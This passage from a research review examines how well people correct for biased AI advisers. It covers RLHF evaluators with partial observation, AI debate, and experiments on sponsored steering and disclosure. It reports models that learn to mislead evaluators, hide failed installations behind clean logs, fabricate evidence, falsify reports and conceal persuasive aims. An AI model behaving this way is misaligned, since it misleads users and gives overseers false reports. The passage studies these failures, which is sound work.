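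Their example is a doctor who consults several medical AI systems. Each system's goal combines good treatment for patients with a bias towards its sponsor's drugs. Any prescription one company gains is lost by the others, so if all the companies take part, the biases cancel and the average of the systems' goals matches the doctor's own.

If the doctor makes worse decisions than she would with a perfectly aligned AI, at least one system must also be doing worse than it would if she knew the best treatment, because her goal is the average of the systems' goals. That system's provider would gain by switching to an honest system that tells her the best treatment. So she can't be misled in equilibrium, as long as any single system can tell her everything she needs to know. The averaging condition ensures that somebody always wants to correct a harmful mistake, as opposed interests do in Milgrom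 and Roberts's model.

The condition fails if every system leans in the same direction, for instance because they all earn more when users keep talking to them, since every weighted average then leans that way too. Collina and colleagues tested how often averaging helps by giving a language model 100 rewordings of one set of instructions and comparing the resulting judgments of 1,000 ethical scenarios. A weighted average matched the original judgments substantially better than any single version did. They found the same when they compared language models' answers to opinion polls with people's. Random differences like these average out more easily than a bias that all the providers have a reason to share.

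Collina and colleagues also relax the assumption that the user is fully rational. In one version, she reports her beliefs honestly during the conversation and then chooses with some randomness, picking better actions more often than worse ones. She still does nearly as well as with an aligned AI. This result also needs a weaker assumption about the information, because an aligned AI would only have to be able to teach her roughly how good each action is, not exactly which is best. But her beliefs in this version are still correct, so the result applies to careless choices and not to credulity.

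In another version, she tries all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best. Providers compete to be chosen, and she again does about as well as she could with an aligned AI. Each conversation is easier for her because she doesn't need to work out whether a claim is misleading. But she has to measure how good her decisions were with each system, because providers will compete to seem helpful if she chooses on that basis.

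### People judging AI debates

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two competing AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that the honest system wins even when the judge couldn't have found the error herself.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested, mostly with human debaters, whether judges are more accurate when they hear two opposing experts instead of one. The judges answered hard questions about a text they hadn't read. In a debate, two experts who had read it argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates, compared with 74% after hearing a single expert who argued for the right answer half the time. More skilled experts seemed to make judges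 more accurate in debates and less accurate when there was no opponent.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and possible answers. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, whereas greater persuasiveness in a single biased sender would normally threaten accuracy.

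These judges could see which of the debaters' quotations from the text were genuine, a check that a credulous user might not have, so the debates combined rivalry with partial verification. The judges also had no strong opinions on the questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 instead. Debate again worked better than a single AI adviser, but it improved accuracy by about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs and by only about 5% for sceptics.

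Most importantly, the experimenters assigned one debater to defend the right answer. This guaranteed that somebody wanted the truth known, which Milgrom and Roberts had to assume. Two AI systems with the same training might prefer the same wrong answer, and then the judge would hear no objection to it.

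## What theories of AI training assume about the human evaluator

Developers also depend on human evaluators when they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. Asking a person about every output would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. They then adjust the AI system so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. The evaluator corresponds to the receiver, and the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do, corresponds to the sender's strategy.

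### Rewarding what looks good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF with an evaluator who can't see everything the system did. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log of messages. She knows what she wants, but she has to guess from the log what happened. She rates a log by averaging the values of the possible events, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. When she compares two logs, she tends to choose the one she rates higher, and does so more reliably when the difference is large.

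The evaluator has a fixed belief about what each log means, whatever policy produced it. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything that happened. Given enough comparisons, it therefore learns how good each course of events looks to her and favours the policy with the highest apparent value.

For a single run, the overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction. Averaged over all of a policy's runs, they satisfy:

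average overestimation − average underestimation = apparent value − true value

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to another policy, if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A policy shows overjustification if it lowers both the underestimation error and the true value. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss the next steps.

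Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. If the trained policy, which has the highest apparent value, is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the best policy. This follows from the equation, because the trained policy looks at least as good as the best policy but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. That gap can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. The theorem describes what form a training failure takes, but not how often training fails.

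### A clean log before and after training

Suppose installations succeed half the time and every success leaves a clean log, with no error messages. At first the assistant hides one failure in ten. Out of 100 installations, 50 succeed and 5 fail with a clean log, so a clean log means a 50/55, or 91%, chance of success. The evaluator knows this from experience, so she rates a clean log 91 and a log with an error 0. Training then rewards the assistant for hiding failures, because each one it hides gets 91 points instead of none.

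| Failures hidden | Clean logs per 100 | True success rate after a clean log | Average rating with a fixed belief | Average overestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 91% | 50 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 67% | 68 | 22.7 |
| 100% | 100 | 50% | 91 | 45.5 |

In the first row, the evaluator's errors almost cancel, because she overrates 5 hidden failures by 91 points each and underrates 50 successes by 9 points each. By the last row, the assistant has become no better at installing software and only half the installations work, but her average rating is 91, which is 41 points too high.

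An evaluator who knows the new policy rates every clean log at 50. She is right on average but learns nothing from the logs, because all 100 look the same.

In an appendix, Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the evaluator knows the exact policy and is an ideal Bayesian who understands the environment, every policy's apparent value equals its true value. Even if she saw no logs, she could give the right average rating by working out how often the policy succeeds. They call these assumptions unrealistic and don't use them in their other results. But the proof shows that deceptive inflation depends on what the evaluator knows, as well as on what she can't see.

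The evaluator with the fixed belief applies Bayes' rule correctly, but she applies it to the old policy, for which 91% was the right figure. An evaluator could also be only partly mistaken. If she noticed some change and lowered her rating of a clean log to 70%, she would correct about half of the 41-point error.

The assistant may still hide failures even if the evaluator knows its policy. When she rates single runs, a clean log scores higher than an error message in every row of the table, by 91 points in the first row and 50 in the last. If she revises her beliefs only after each round of training, the assistant still ends up hiding every failure, much as the manager in the signal-jamming model inflates results even though the observer discounts them. Hiding gains the assistant nothing only if the ratings compare whole policies, since the true success rate is 50% in every row.

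An evaluator also can't protect herself just by being suspicious. In Lang and colleagues' own version, an empty log means either that the assistant hid a failed installation or that it never tried. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 points, a hidden one −6 and not trying 0. If the evaluator thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability p, she values it at −6p, which is better than a visible failure whenever p is below 5/6. More suspicion than that removes the reason to hide failures, but it can lead the assistant to attempt installations it should leave alone. In one simulation, the installation had only a 10% chance of success and the evaluator was 90% sure that an empty log hid a failure. The assistant learned to attempt the installation anyway, because an empty log would have looked worse to her than a visible failure.

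### Why a helpful assistant may withhold information

An assistant that shares the user's goals has no reason to seek undeserved approval. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) asks whether such an assistant would ever give the user less information than it could. In the paper's model, the assistant and the user want the same outcome, but only the user knows exactly what that outcome is, and each may see things the other can't.

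Emmons and colleagues speak of "interference" rather than "deception" because they find that interference doesn't by itself give the user false beliefs. If she knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works, interference only makes her less certain. Her beliefs stay calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If the policy keeps changing, she also needs to know the initial policy and the rule by which it changes. She doesn't need to know the exact policy if she can assign a calibrated probability to each possible one.

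They also define the contrary case, in which a user "observes naively" by acting as though nobody had interfered with what she sees. If a thermometer shows 37 degrees, she assumes the temperature is 37 degrees and doesn't ask whether the assistant had a reason to show her that number. The evaluator who still reads a clean log as 91% after training is a milder case, because she allows for some hiding but not for the current amount.

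One example shows how much the assistant's goal matters. An installation succeeds half the time, and the user can then run an experiment that gains her 1 if the software works and loses her 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment would lose her 0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has succeeded, and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, which reveals its own errors.

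With the same payoffs in the clean-log example, a user who runs the experiment after every clean log gains 0.4 on average when the assistant hides one failure in ten. When the assistant hides every failure, a user who knows the policy stops running experiments and gets 0, while a user with the fixed belief still runs them all and loses 0.5. The interference therefore lowers the first user's payoff by 0.4 and the second's by 0.9, and the second user's larger loss is due to her systematic error.

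Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons why even a perfectly aligned assistant might withhold or alter information:

- **It may know something it can't say.** A user asks for a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her system. If it can't send her a message, it can remove the incompatible versions from the list. She then picks a version that works, even if she takes the list at face value.
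- **It may need to learn what she wants.** The assistant could make a choice between two similar computers look like a choice between two different types. Her answer reveals which type she prefers, and the assistant can use this when it chooses for her later.
- **She may decide better with less information.** People tend to make more mistakes when the options are close in value, and a summary can hide how close they are.

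A numerical example illustrates the third reason. One of two settings for a program is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual tells the user which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. With the summary, she chooses between 0 and an average of 4. Under the model of imperfect choice, she picks the better setting 98% of the time and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she almost never errs when the difference is 7, but she picks the better setting only 73% of the time when the difference is 1, so her average falls to about 3.86.

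The first two reasons disappear if the user and the assistant can communicate freely and understand each other, though real communication takes time and can fail. Missing information is therefore weak evidence of a misaligned assistant. The list of versions also shows why the user's knowledge of the policy matters so much. A shortened list contains less information than the full list if she doesn't know how the assistant shortened it, but more if she does.

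### Which assumption fits real evaluators

Real evaluators seldom know the policy. They usually judge outputs from a system that is still changing, and they may never find out whether an answer they approved was right. Jin and colleagues' receivers corrected much better when they learned the truth after every round, but a table of statistics about senders didn't help them. Assuming that evaluators hold a fixed belief therefore seems a better first approximation than assuming they fully know the policy, at least over a short period of training.

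The best-known test with people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers applied RLHF to two small language models, and people judged the outputs from before and after training. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

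For the question task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general ratings of chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved: before / after | All judgments that were wrong: before / after |
|---|---|---|
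| Questions, specific reward | 41.0% / 65.1% | 42.9% / 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% / 70.2% | 40.8% / 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% / 47.9% | 31.3% / 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, though the models had hardly become more accurate. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the student evaluators' tests. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the rise in approvals.

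With the specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. A rational receiver who knew the policy would never do worse than chance on average. But Wen and colleagues didn't tell the evaluators which model had produced an output, which made the comparison fair but kept them from adjusting for the change in policy. The experiment shows what happens when evaluators can't update, but not how many would have corrected for the change if they had known about it.

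In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the claim that ordinary training had produced these models (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received no passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right, and the language model seldom had enough text to determine the right answer.

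Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but unlike the original model, the newer one still didn't lose accuracy while gaining reward. So the newer model or some other change must account for part of the difference.

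They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. The approval rates in the table are still good evidence that people approve more wrong answers from models trained this way, though poor evidence of how often normal RLHF produces such models. Both results fit Lang and colleagues' theory, since a reward model without access to the passage is an extreme case of an evaluator with too little information.

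Later work supports the underlying concern but doesn't measure how large the problem is for human evaluators. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training language models only to shift beliefs made them use substantially more dishonest tactics, because the reward didn't depend on whether the persuasion was honest. Combining rewards that also depended on tactics with explicit guidance and a better starting model made the models more honest and more persuasive.

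Current systems also produce something like the misleading clean log. *EVIDENT* (2026) examined commercial AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. It found that 48.6% of runs were true successes, while another 34.5% looked successful but lacked the necessary evidence. One agent recommended a course as suitable for beginners without opening the page that described it. Such a recommendation may still be right, but an evaluator who read only the final answers would have overrated these agents. The study doesn't show that training on human approval caused the problem.

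When the evaluator is a machine, developers sometimes measure how often it makes mistakes and adjust the rewards to compensate. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) warns that this adjustment can also go out of date, because the error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches new situations. Training can also make a system more responsive to its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected its willingness to falsify reports much more late in training than early on.

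Assuming that evaluators have a fixed belief overstates their consistency, because it implies that they have stable values and read the same output the same way every time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that many people's ratings were inconsistent and that the inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

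### Modelling what evaluators believe

If evaluators can't correct for what they don't see, developers might be able to correct for it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose working out what an evaluator believed had happened and treating her rating as a judgment of that. They start from a well-known case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. Standard training would reward that position. A developer who knew the evaluators thought they saw a grasp could reward real grasping instead.

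This works even if the evaluator is credulous, as long as the developer knows how she misreads what she sees. But her ratings may still not reveal what she values. Suppose that she values a success at 1 and a hidden failure at 0, and believes that 10 in 11 clean logs are successes. She rates a clean log at 10/11. If she valued a success at 0.9 and a hidden failure at 1, she would give it exactly the same rating:

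(10/11 × 0.9) + (1/11 × 1) = 10/11

A developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly still can't tell these two sets of values apart, and a system trained on the second would hide failures. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator also rates clean logs from another setting, where she believes they mean success only half the time. She would rate those logs at 0.5 under the first set of values and at 0.95 under the second. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to remove all such ambiguity.

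Lang and colleagues had already tested the idea in four simulated cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors because the ratings were ambiguous. The researchers also proved that without such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values.

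For real tasks, nobody can write down a person's beliefs about everything an AI system might have done. Lang and Forré therefore assume people think in terms of a limited number of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. A developer doesn't need to know exactly which features a person uses, as long as they have a larger model that is complete and can represent all of that person's possible values and ratings. Lang and Forré suggest building this model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their theoretical paper doesn't test this. A larger model also tends to leave more ambiguity, because more sets of values fit the same ratings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that existing methods require specifying the possible beliefs by hand, which isn't feasible for open-ended tasks.

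Even perfect ratings during training wouldn't guarantee an honest system. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI weather reporter whose developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall but not about sunshine. One system might learn to report what it believes, and another to give whatever answer the evaluators would judge true. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training, both systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the first system rather than the second. The two would answer differently only when the evaluators were wrong, and the evaluators' approval would then no longer show which system the developers had.

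## How far people correct for AI advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models in Crawford and Sobel's game, and the models mostly reported the true number plus their own bias. Users who take such a report at face value will be wrong by exactly that bias, which they could subtract if they knew it.

A prompt that stressed honesty had almost the same effect as one telling the model to maximise its own payoff. The models could also have behaved more strategically than they did. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models often named a correct interval (in up to 99% of messages for the best of them), while the other four almost never did.

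Using intervals would have lowered the models' scores, because the receiver had learned to subtract the bias and vague messages only made its estimates less precise. The experiment therefore doesn't show what models would do if vagueness raised their scores, or if they could gain by adding b/α for a partly credulous audience.

No person played the receiver, so the experiment does not estimate the uncorrected share. The researchers also knew the bias they gave the model, whereas real users usually have to learn from experience how far to trust an adviser.

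### Learning from an adviser's record

Jones and colleagues tested how well people correct for AI advisers. In four experiments, participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser, usually a language model, argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned.

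In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation. In some versions of Experiment 3, participants saw a single line stating an answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth round.

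| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Starting confidence | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
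| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Another person | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

As in the disclosure game, people corrected much better when they got feedback. Experiment 3 is the strongest evidence for this because the researchers assigned feedback at random. The adviser's last answer in that experiment was also always false, so everyone it persuaded gave up a correct answer.

Giving up a correct answer was sometimes reasonable. Participants were badly overconfident: 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose a participant initially thinks an adviser's accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After the adviser has been right four times out of four, Bayes' rule gives it a 5/6 chance of being right again. If the participant has a 55% chance of being right, and the two make mistakes independently, the adviser is about 80% likely to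 be right when they disagree. So the 67% who followed an adviser with a perfect record had good reason to.

By the same calculation, an adviser that had been wrong four times had about a 14% chance of being right. A rational receiver would have kept her own answer, but 21% of participants switched.

This allows a rough estimate of how much of the distortion participants failed to correct. A credulous participant would always adopt the adviser's answer, and a rational one who had seen four errors never would. Jones and colleagues calculate that, given how confident participants were, about 3% would have switched by chance. Allowing for this, about 19% of the distortion went uncorrected. In Experiment 1, where participants were unsure of their answers and about 40% would have switched by chance, the same method gives 35%.

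Both figures are uncertain. The groups were small, and the 21% in Experiment 3 wasn't significantly above chance. In Experiment 1, the adviser's last answer was true for half of the participants, so some of those who switched may have recognised a sound argument.

The groups without feedback don't allow an estimate, because what a rational receiver would do depends on what she already believes about AI advisers. If she expects them to be right 90% of the time, she should usually follow them. The researchers also had the adviser agree with each participant on two of the first four questions, and the participant had been wrong on two of the four. Participants therefore couldn't use agreement to judge its accuracy and had only its arguments to go on.

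Participants relied heavily on the AI adviser even before it had a track record. In Experiment 4, 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation switched to its answer. Participants therefore needed feedback mainly to learn when to stop trusting it.

### What a conversation adds

In Experiment 3, conversations persuaded 42% of participants and one-line hints persuaded 17%. But a good record didn't help the conversational adviser significantly more than it helped the hints. Participants may have learned whether the adviser's answers were usually right, without developing any special trust by talking to it.

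Conversation did help some people resist false claims. Jones and colleagues pooled the rounds in which an adviser's record didn't determine whether its current claim was true. Among participants who were 50% confident in their own answer, AI advisers were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive when they argued for the truth than when they argued against it. Among those who were 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points. One-line hints showed no such difference, so confident participants may have used the conversation to find weak points in the adviser's case. But people often consult AI systems about things they are unsure of, which limits how much this resistance helps them.

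People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as experts were not. Advisers who flattered the participant in their first message succeeded more often. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, though, so it may not have caused the difference.

Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with other participants who acted as advisers under the same instructions. Overall, decision-makers ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. A perfect record helped the AI advisers but made no significant difference for the humans. One possible reason is that the human advisers explained even true answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with 5% for the AI advisers.

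### Mistakes or deliberate deception

Participants who got feedback could tell how often an adviser had been wrong, but not why. In Experiment 1, participants whose adviser had always been wrong, because it had been instructed to argue for false answers, rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale).

The right correction depends on why the advice is wrong. A receiver should give less weight to an adviser that makes honest mistakes, but if the adviser pushes in a known direction, she should subtract the bias. Advice from a consistent deceiver can even be useful on a question with two answers, since the receiver can choose the other one. A user who mistakes deception for incompetence may also keep trusting the system on subjects where she thinks it is competent.

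People also followed advisers they recognised as unreliable. Participants in the always-wrong group of Experiment 1 rated their adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61% still adopted its last answer.

The first three experiments used psychology students with an average age of about 21 and GPT-4.5, an older model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Experiment 4 used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, but it had no group without feedback. The change of model may matter because GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false position during the conversation, while GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations.

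### When mistakes cost money

Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for correct answers, so some may have had little reason to resist. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether money makes people more careful. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say they didn't know. Some could also get advice from an AI system that the researchers expected to be wrong about nearly all of these details.

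Access to this advice made people much less likely to admit ignorance. In the first experiment, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 36% to 6%. In the experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake answered correctly 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. The advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers, as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

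In three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. Each cell shows the share of correct answers, first without money at stake and then with it.

| Experiment | No AI advice | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 28% / 33% | 10% / 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | 28% / 27% | 11% / 16% |
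| Advice shown automatically, with reminders | 27% / 27% | 7% / 14% |

Financial incentives made people ask for advice less often when asking was optional, and override it more often when it appeared automatically. The accuracy gap between people with and without AI shrank by about a tenth in one experiment and about a third in the other two. People can evidently resist wrong advice better when they have a reason to, but these small incentives left most of the gap in place.

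The AI system had no motive for participants to correct for, so the remaining damage doesn't measure the share of a sender's bias that people fail to correct for. Participants also didn't know that the system was bad at this kind of question, and someone who had usually found AI systems reliable could reasonably have trusted it. Marcoccia and colleagues chose a system that would fail, and the stronger models they checked often got most of the questions right.

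### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

An AI shopping assistant with products to promote is closer to the theory's biased sender. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books that came up to be sponsored.

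Some participants used a search engine that listed the sponsored books first. Others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five leading language models. In one version, the assistant put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these added "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In another, the assistant had instructions to hide its aim.

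The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
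| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Against that baseline, persuasion had a large effect, while the chat format alone had little. When the assistant tried to persuade people without a label or warning, only 22% noticed any bias, though those who did could usually name the promoted books. Even fewer people noticed when the assistant hid its aim, but it was also less persuasive.

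The assistant relied more on selective emphasis than on false claims. It wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and it often added caveats about the books it wasn't promoting. Those caveats were the tactic most closely associated with success, but this was only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

The labels and warning had little effect. Persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 points compared with neutral chat, and 28.7 points, or 83% of that increase, remained when people had been warned. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the warning could have removed anywhere from none of the effect to about a third of it. The researchers also recruited the two groups about two weeks apart.

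That 83% measures how much influence remained, not how much error there was in readers' choices. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and the researchers had no independent measure of which book would have suited each reader best.

The researchers offered participants $1 in place of their chosen book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group. So the experiment shows that AI systems can steer shoppers, but not that the steering harmed them.

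It doesn't show that the steering was harmless either. The offer shows only whether a book was worth more than $1 to its reader, and most people in every group preferred the dollar. Someone might have kept a sponsored book worth $2 to her when another book would have been worth $5. Real sponsorship also isn't random, and a company may pay the most to promote products that shoppers would otherwise pass over.

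*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) separates steering from harm by simulating shoppers with known preferences. An assistant asked each shopper one question about what mattered most, and a separate program then recommended a product. When Li told the assistant to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the program recommended the sponsored product in 70% of 40 cases, up from 40%. The shopper was worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. In the 16 cases where the sponsored product was the best choice, the slanted question did no harm.

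A milder instruction that mentioned only that the platform would benefit from a sale changed none of the choices. A recommender that used Bayes' rule made much the same mistakes as a language model, because neither had information that the question was slanted. No real shoppers took part, so the simulation shows how such steering could cause harm but doesn't measure how often it does.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

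A more detailed warning worked better in an experiment on political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no disclosure, some saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated, and others saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions. Those instructions included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

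Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. The label probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI system. The chatbot was unusually persuasive, partly because the researchers chose issues on which an earlier study had found large effects. By comparison, one AI-written message shifted policy attitudes by about 6 points in a large study cited by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*.

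Half of the chatbot's influence therefore remained after full disclosure. The uncorrected share could be lower, because some of that influence may have been justified. The chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and a rational listener may learn something even from a biased advocate. If its arguments justified a rise of 3 points, people without a disclosure moved 9.6 points too far and people with the full disclosure moved 3.3 points too far, which leaves about 34% of the excess uncorrected. The experiment can't establish the true share, because nobody knows how much the arguments should have moved people.

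The chatbot also had no information about which disclosure people had seen, so it couldn't push harder in response, as human advisers did when they had to disclose a conflict of interest. The experiment therefore measures how disclosure affects the receiver while the sender stays the same. A developer who trained a chatbot on conversations with warned users might get a different result.

Warnings about flattery seem to work less well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Another version of the banner added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

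Both warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But neither significantly changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the chatbot distorted their judgments or what share of the distortion remained.

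The political disclosure may have worked better because people learned from it which way the chatbot would push. People warned that a chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong still have to judge whether they are wrong this time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the book shoppers could see which products the assistant was promoting. They may have had little reason to resist, since a sponsored book could be as enjoyable as any other.

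### Trusting advice without following it

People can also think highly of AI advice without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a language model, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

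Participants rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and these differences weren't statistically significant. Trust ratings alone would have suggested a much larger effect on people's decisions.

But the AI adviser was not instructed to push donations up or down. When AI advisers suggested an amount, it averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. 87% of AI advisers also affirmed what the participant already planned, compared with 47% of human advisers. With so little pressure either way, participants had almost nothing to correct for, so the experiment gives no estimate of the uncorrected share. The book shoppers changed their choices far more when the assistant had a product to promote.
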